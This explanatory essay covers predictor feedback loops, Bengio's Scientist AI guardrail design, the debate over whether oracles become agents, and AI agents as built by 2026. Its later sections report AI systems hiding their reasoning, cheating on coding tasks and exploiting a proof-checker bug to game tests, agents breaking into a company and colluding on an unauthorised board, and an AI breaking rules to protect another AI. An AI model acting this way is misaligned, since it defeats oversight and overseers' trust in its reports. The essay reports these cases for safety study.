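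Training on data that the model has influenced creates a feedback loop, but it doesn't by itself select for influence. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) describes this loop in language models that learn from data shaped by their own deployment. In related work, *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI systems. They concluded that such text can make models behave as it describes, even though the training didn't reward influencing anyone. Developers would select for influence if they kept only the outputs that users accepted or that led to a sale, and trained the next model on those. As with repeated outcome conditioning, that model would learn from examples chosen for their effects.

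Automatic execution, in which a program carries out a predictor's recommendations without asking anyone, makes the predictor's influence stronger. It doesn't select between predictors, but it can determine whether steering produces a smaller error than forecasting accurately. Suppose that staff who review each forecast halve its influence, so that the event happens with probability $0.3 + 0.4p$. The accurate announcement is still 0.5, with an expected error of 0.25, but announcing 0 or 1 now has an expected error of 0.3. Choosing the version with the smallest error would therefore select the accurate forecast. If the company removes the review without changing the model or how it measures error, the influence doubles, the formula is $0.1 + 0.8p$ again, and the same comparison would select steering.

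Krueger and colleagues mention a medical case that shows the danger of automatic execution without any selection. A model trained on hospital records predicted a lower risk for pneumonia patients with asthma because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A program that automatically gave less care to patients with low predicted risk would take away the treatment that had lowered these patients' risk. Retraining on the results might eventually correct the prediction, but only after some of them had gone without the care they needed.

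## Whether a predictor can be kept from becoming an agent

Selecting predictors by the effects of their outputs can produce predictors that steer events, so one remedy is to keep those effects out of training. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is developing a design based on this remedy, called Scientist AI, at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed the design without equations. In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues published a formal safety argument for the design's central component, a network they call the Predictor.

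LawZero says agency depends on affordances (the means to act), goal-directedness and intelligence, and that a system can have more or less of each. Scientist AI limits affordances and goal-directedness but not intelligence.

### Recording who said what

A language model learns to continue text written by people who flatter, deceive and want to stay alive, so it may learn to write as they would. Bengio and colleagues suspect that this imitation, amplified by reinforcement learning from human feedback, causes much of the worrying behaviour of current systems. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that breaks safety rules to protect another AI, even though this doesn't serve the user's goal.

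The training data for Scientist AI would therefore record who said what. A program would rewrite every source as a statement that is either true or false. "Hello!", which is neither, would become "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" A sentence from the Flat Earth Society's website would become a record that the society made that claim in 2025. Only direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements would enter the data as facts.

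Training must also include the truth of each recorded claim as a possible explanation for why it was recorded. Suppose a battery has a 50% chance of lasting ten hours. Its maker would claim ten hours in a brochure with probability 0.9 if that were true and 0.6 if it were false. A language model that continues the brochure should predict that the claim appears with probability (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.75. But the Predictor should give the probability that the battery lasts ten hours, given that the claim appears in the brochure, which is 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6.

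In general, the correct answer is the Bayesian posterior

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n),$$

the probability of statement $y$ in context $x$ after updating a prior $P_0$ on the $n$ records in the dataset $D_n$. The prior favours explanations with short descriptions. The training error must be zero only if the network gives this probability for every question, so more computing should bring its answers closer to the posterior. Bengio and colleagues call such answers honest, though they can still be wrong if the data are poor.

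All this depends on the network learning what "x is true" means, even though its data outside science and mathematics consist almost entirely of claims. If it instead learned to estimate whether well-informed people would say x, its answers would still look right wherever those people are right. Bengio and colleagues expect the network to learn the facts, because a single fact can explain many records at once, including measurements, translations and contradictions, but they present this as an assumption to test. In their design, a second component called the Explainer also writes out possible reasons for an answer so that people can check them. They acknowledge, however, that a network may contain knowledge that never appears in such explanations.

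### Keeping effects out of training

The safety argument relies on consequence-invariance, the requirement that no step in training depend on the actual or predicted effects of deploying the network's answers. This rules out RL that rewards outcomes. It also rules out keeping whichever version has the smallest error after deployment, the procedure that favoured steering in the forecast example.

The network may still predict consequences, including those of its own answers. It treats a published answer as an intervention, which is the fix Ortega and colleagues proposed for self-delusion. A later training run can use a larger dataset that includes observations made after deployment as ordinary records.

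A toy example in the paper shows what the formal version of the requirement would prevent. A marker on a number line moves one place left or right at each step. If the network outputs a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 that the marker will move right, that becomes the true probability. The network could therefore steer the marker to +10 using only accurate forecasts, by outputting 3/4 whenever the marker is to the left of +10 and 1/4 whenever it is to the right.

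The formal definition swaps futures that are equally likely under the prior, here by exchanging left and right, and requires the same treatment of both. A network that outputs 3/4 at position 4 must then output 1/4 at position −4. It can pull the marker towards +10 only if it pulls equally hard towards −10 from the mirror-image position. But it can still hold the marker at 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse. They require the training process to be symmetric, so a partly trained network may not be, and they say the symmetry is hard to confirm by testing.

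Announcing a forecast can help make it come true, as when a newspaper forecasts a bank run, so several different forecasts can each be accurate if announced. In Scientist AI, the scaffold chooses between them by a written rule, such as preferring the one with the least predicted harm. The choice still affects what happens, but people can read and change the rule.

The scaffold also contains a guardrail that withholds risky answers. Before releasing an answer, the guardrail has the network estimate the probability $p$ of a harm the designers specified, both if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by at least a set threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the probability of harm is 1% if the answer is withheld. An answer that raises the probability to 3% adds about 1.1 to the log-odds,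 so the guardrail withholds it. An answer that raises it to 1.2% adds only about 0.18, so the guardrail releases it.

But ten such answers could together raise the probability to about 6%, so Bengio and colleagues have to assume separately that a whole series of releases stays within an overall limit. They also assume that saying nothing is the cautious choice, which may be false in a medical emergency.

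### What the theorem bounds

The main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than the overall limit, compared with never answering anything. Bengio and colleagues sort possible Predictors into bands with similar training error. Let $R$ be the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random, and let $C$ be the most that training can multiply this fraction within a band. Then at every step of training,

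$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R.$$

If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band at the start, and training multiplies that fraction by at most 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million.

The proof takes only a few lines, so the result depends almost entirely on whether $C$ and $R$ are small. The paper does not measure either and says that they cannot be computed directly in practice.

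It argues that $R$ is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. For example, such harm might occur only if a mental-health chatbot's guardrail let through 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If each error independently had a probability of 1 in 100, the probability of all 10,000 occurring would be $10^{-20000}$. Bengio and colleagues say this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

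Assuming independence is very optimistic here, because a network's errors often have a common cause. A network that wrongly treated one kind of flattery as harmless might pass all 10,000 replies because of that single mistake, making the probability closer to 1 in 100. The paper acknowledges that errors could be correlated in a harmful way, which would weaken the bound.

The case for a small $C$ is that training contains no signal about which Predictors would cause harm, so it could favour dangerous ones only by accident. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't help if $R$ is already large. In an online discussion of the 2025 paper, a commenter imagined drawing random weights for a network until its error happened to be low, and doubted that anyone would consider this safer than ordinary training. $R$ describes networks chosen this way. Evan Hubinger and colleagues raised the possibility that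 compact networks that predict well tend to contain planners with aims of their own. If so, $R$ could be substantial even if $C$ is small. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a planner would still have to distort many estimates of harm, which would raise the training error as long as training includes enough questions about harm.

The theorem also defines danger by the posterior rather than by what would actually happen, so it doesn't cover hazards that the data don't reveal. It excludes deliberate misuse, honest mistakes and groups of interacting Predictors. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. It also claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but that is true at most of hidden goals, since a more accurate Predictor is also more useful to someone who wants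 to build an agent from it.

Much of the design does not exist yet. Bengio and colleagues list what the program that rewrites the data must do but give no complete algorithm for it. They believe a training objective with the required symmetry is possible but have not trained a Predictor with one. In late July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing power from the chip maker NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components at scale.

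### An oracle whose answers go into a robot

Even if every assumption held, people could still make the Predictor part of an agent. Bengio and colleagues state in their abstract that their guarantees concern goals that arise inside the Predictor and do not prevent its use in an agentic system. The 2025 paper describes how someone might ask the system what to do to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, give it the resulting observations and ask again. The same scaffold loop makes a software agent out of a language model, and SayCan used PaLM in a similar way. The Scientist AI scaffold may also take proposals from an untrusted agent and have the Predictor screen them, so the complete system can be an agent by design.

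Readers of the 2025 paper disagreed online about whether such use makes the Predictor itself an agent. One wrote that it is an agent if anyone plans to act on its advice or run the experiments it suggests. Another wrote that a network that classifies chess moves by quality becomes a player as soon as someone treats its classifications as moves. The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained worked in much the same way.

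A defender of oracles replied that powerful agents are worrying because they choose their outputs to bring about certain outcomes, even when people try to prevent those outcomes. Such an agent has to change its answer if people are going to react differently. An oracle's answers, the defender argued, depend on something like truth, whatever people do with them (leaving aside self-fulfilling prophecies). A critic then asked about a user who has the oracle write a robot's code and installs whatever it outputs.

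The form of an answer does not show whether the system that gave it is an agent. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) points out that a caller receives a response from an agentic oracle just as from an ordinary one. The paper counts an oracle as agentic if it can act in an environment or if it pursues a goal by itself, for example by breaking the goal into steps, checking partial results and revising its plan. One can still test the two positions in the dispute by changing what happens to the answer.

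Suppose the warehouse cart has a 4% chance of hitting something if it takes the side aisle. A truthful oracle asked for that probability answers 4%, whether the program that receives the answer closes the aisle above 3% or above 5%. A system that was trying to get the cart down the aisle would give the stricter program a lower number, such as 2%, to keep it open. By the standard of Kenton and colleagues, the oracle is not an agent, because it would give the same answer even if the answer had different effects.

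Suppose the user asks which control program would deliver the most parcels in an hour, and automatically installs the one the oracle names. Program A would deliver 60, and program B would deliver 63 by ignoring the emergency stop, so the true answer is B. If an engineer swaps the wires to the cart's motors and tells the oracle, the true answer changes to a program that works with the new wiring. The oracle still chooses its answer because it is true, but which answer is true depends on what each program would do. Together, the oracle, the question and the automatic installation select the cart's behavior by its results.

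Refusing requests for plans would not keep an oracle from becoming part of an agent. A short script could query the oracle for the number of parcels each of 1,000 programs would deliver, then install the program with the highest predicted number. The script would use the oracle as a world model, just as the search procedure in V-JEPA 2-AC uses its predictor.

The defender is therefore right about the oracle itself, but the critics' point holds for the system that people build around it. The difference still matters for safety. A truthful oracle will say what program B does about the emergency stop, but only if a person or a guardrail asks. An agent whose goal is to complete the deliveries might have reason to conceal it even when asked.

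The defender accepted that a feedback loop around an oracle could in principle create an agent as dangerous as one trained by RL on long tasks, but was much less worried about asking for a single plan. The writer who gave the chess example agreed that people can choose to turn oracles into agents, but was not sure that they "can easily choose not to".

### Why people might build agents anyway

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, for neglecting what he called tool AI. Like navigation software, a tool AI may calculate the best action, but it shows that action to a person, along with the likely results and the alternatives, instead of carrying it out as an agent would. Karnofsky thought even a very general AI could be extremely useful as a tool and much safer than an agent.

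Stuart Armstrong replied to this kind of proposal in "Tools want to become agents" (2014). Suppose a very capable tool must find the best plan for some goal using its user's resources. The tool is one of those resources, perhaps the most powerful, so the best plan may be to put the tool in charge or to ensure that the user always follows its advice. The argument has the same structure as the question about the cart. It applies to requests for plans, and much less to a system that only estimates the probability of events.

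In "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents would beat tools in the market even if no tool ever proposed becoming an agent. One reason is speed. If a model takes 2 seconds for each of 100 steps, an agent finishes in just over 3 minutes, while a tool that waits 2 minutes for a person to approve each step takes almost three and a half hours. The other reason is that agents can become more intelligent by choosing which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use their computing power.

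Scientist AI is partly a response to the second point. The 2025 paper claims that probabilistic predictions are enough to design good experiments without RL. In the formal version, the scaffold can search databases or run code, but success for any learned component that selects these operations must be defined as better predictions, not effects on the world. The drawbacks of this restriction are unclear. The commenter who imagined random weights also noted that a less agentic method might need more computing to reach the same ability, and that a larger system might bring back some of the agency the method was meant to avoid.

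Rohin Shah discussed the economic argument in "Will humans build goal-directed agents?" (2019). People have goals and want AI to help achieve them, so the combination of person and AI should be goal-directed. This doesn't require the AI itself to be goal-directed, but if it becomes much more capable than the person, leaving nearly every decision to it will be more efficient. Shah added that goal-directed systems are usefully predictable, in the way that someone playing a chess champion can predict who will win without being able to predict the champion's moves.

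Eric Drexler offered an alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services. Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. One service could develop new ones. Companies could then get very broad capabilities without building a single agent that pursues long-term goals across all of them. This counters the claim that general ability requires a general agent, but companies would still gain speed by letting services call one another without waiting for a person.

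Other researchers accepted that people would build agents and argued that some kinds would be safer than others. In "Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe" (2023), Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini pointed out that agents made from language models can store their goals, plans and memories as ordinary sentences. A person can read and correct the goal and the plan. In a network trained from the start by RL, any goal is encoded somewhere in the weights.

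### What developers had built by 2026

Developers have mostly done what Gwern and Shah expected. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of its aim as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It also describes Claude Code, Anthropic's software engineering agent, which independently does work that skilled engineers usually do. Programmers built the agent loops on purpose, so no tool had to recommend that it be turned into an agent, as happens in Armstrong's argument.

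The pressure may grow as agents improve. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, expect that tasks that still require people would become economic bottlenecks, giving companies more reason to automate them. They acknowledge that regulation, accidents or public opposition could slow this.

Drexler's picture fits some existing systems. A coding agent usually takes its goal from a request and stops when it has finished the task. But the same general model can write software, search the web and control a robot, and developers are competing to lengthen the tasks it can do unsupervised. Limits on time and spending are settings in a scaffold, and anyone who runs the scaffold can raise them.

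The claim that these agents are readable has become less accurate as training has changed. In 2023 most of what made a language model an agent was in its prompt and scaffold, where people could read it. RL on whole tasks moves some of that into the weights. A model's written reasoning can also leave out some of what produces its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answers to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found, also in 2025, that penalising a model for writing about its intention to cheat on programming tasks could lead it to keep cheating without writing about it.

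Text still helps people find out what went wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. The messages were readable, but that did not stop the attack. Genewein and colleagues think such incidents are probably not isolated bugs, because automated evaluators check mostly for behaviour that their designers anticipated.

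In one experiment, agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread. Other agents pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the cheating. The researchers thought the agents could have contained it if they had been able to impose sanctions or call in the experimenters.

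Scientist AI could fill such a role without being an agent itself. In an example in *AI Safety*, an agent proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates what the patch might do, and other parts of the system provide independent verification and operational controls. LawZero now presents the design largely as a guardrail for other companies' agents. The guardrail is meant to make those agents safer, on the assumption that companies will build them. The Predictor's task is also harder than answering a scientist's questions, because it has to recognise a harmful plan from an agent that may be trying to get the plan approved. LawZero says that the safety argument does not cover larger agentic systems built on the Predictor, and that its researchers are now working on such extensions.
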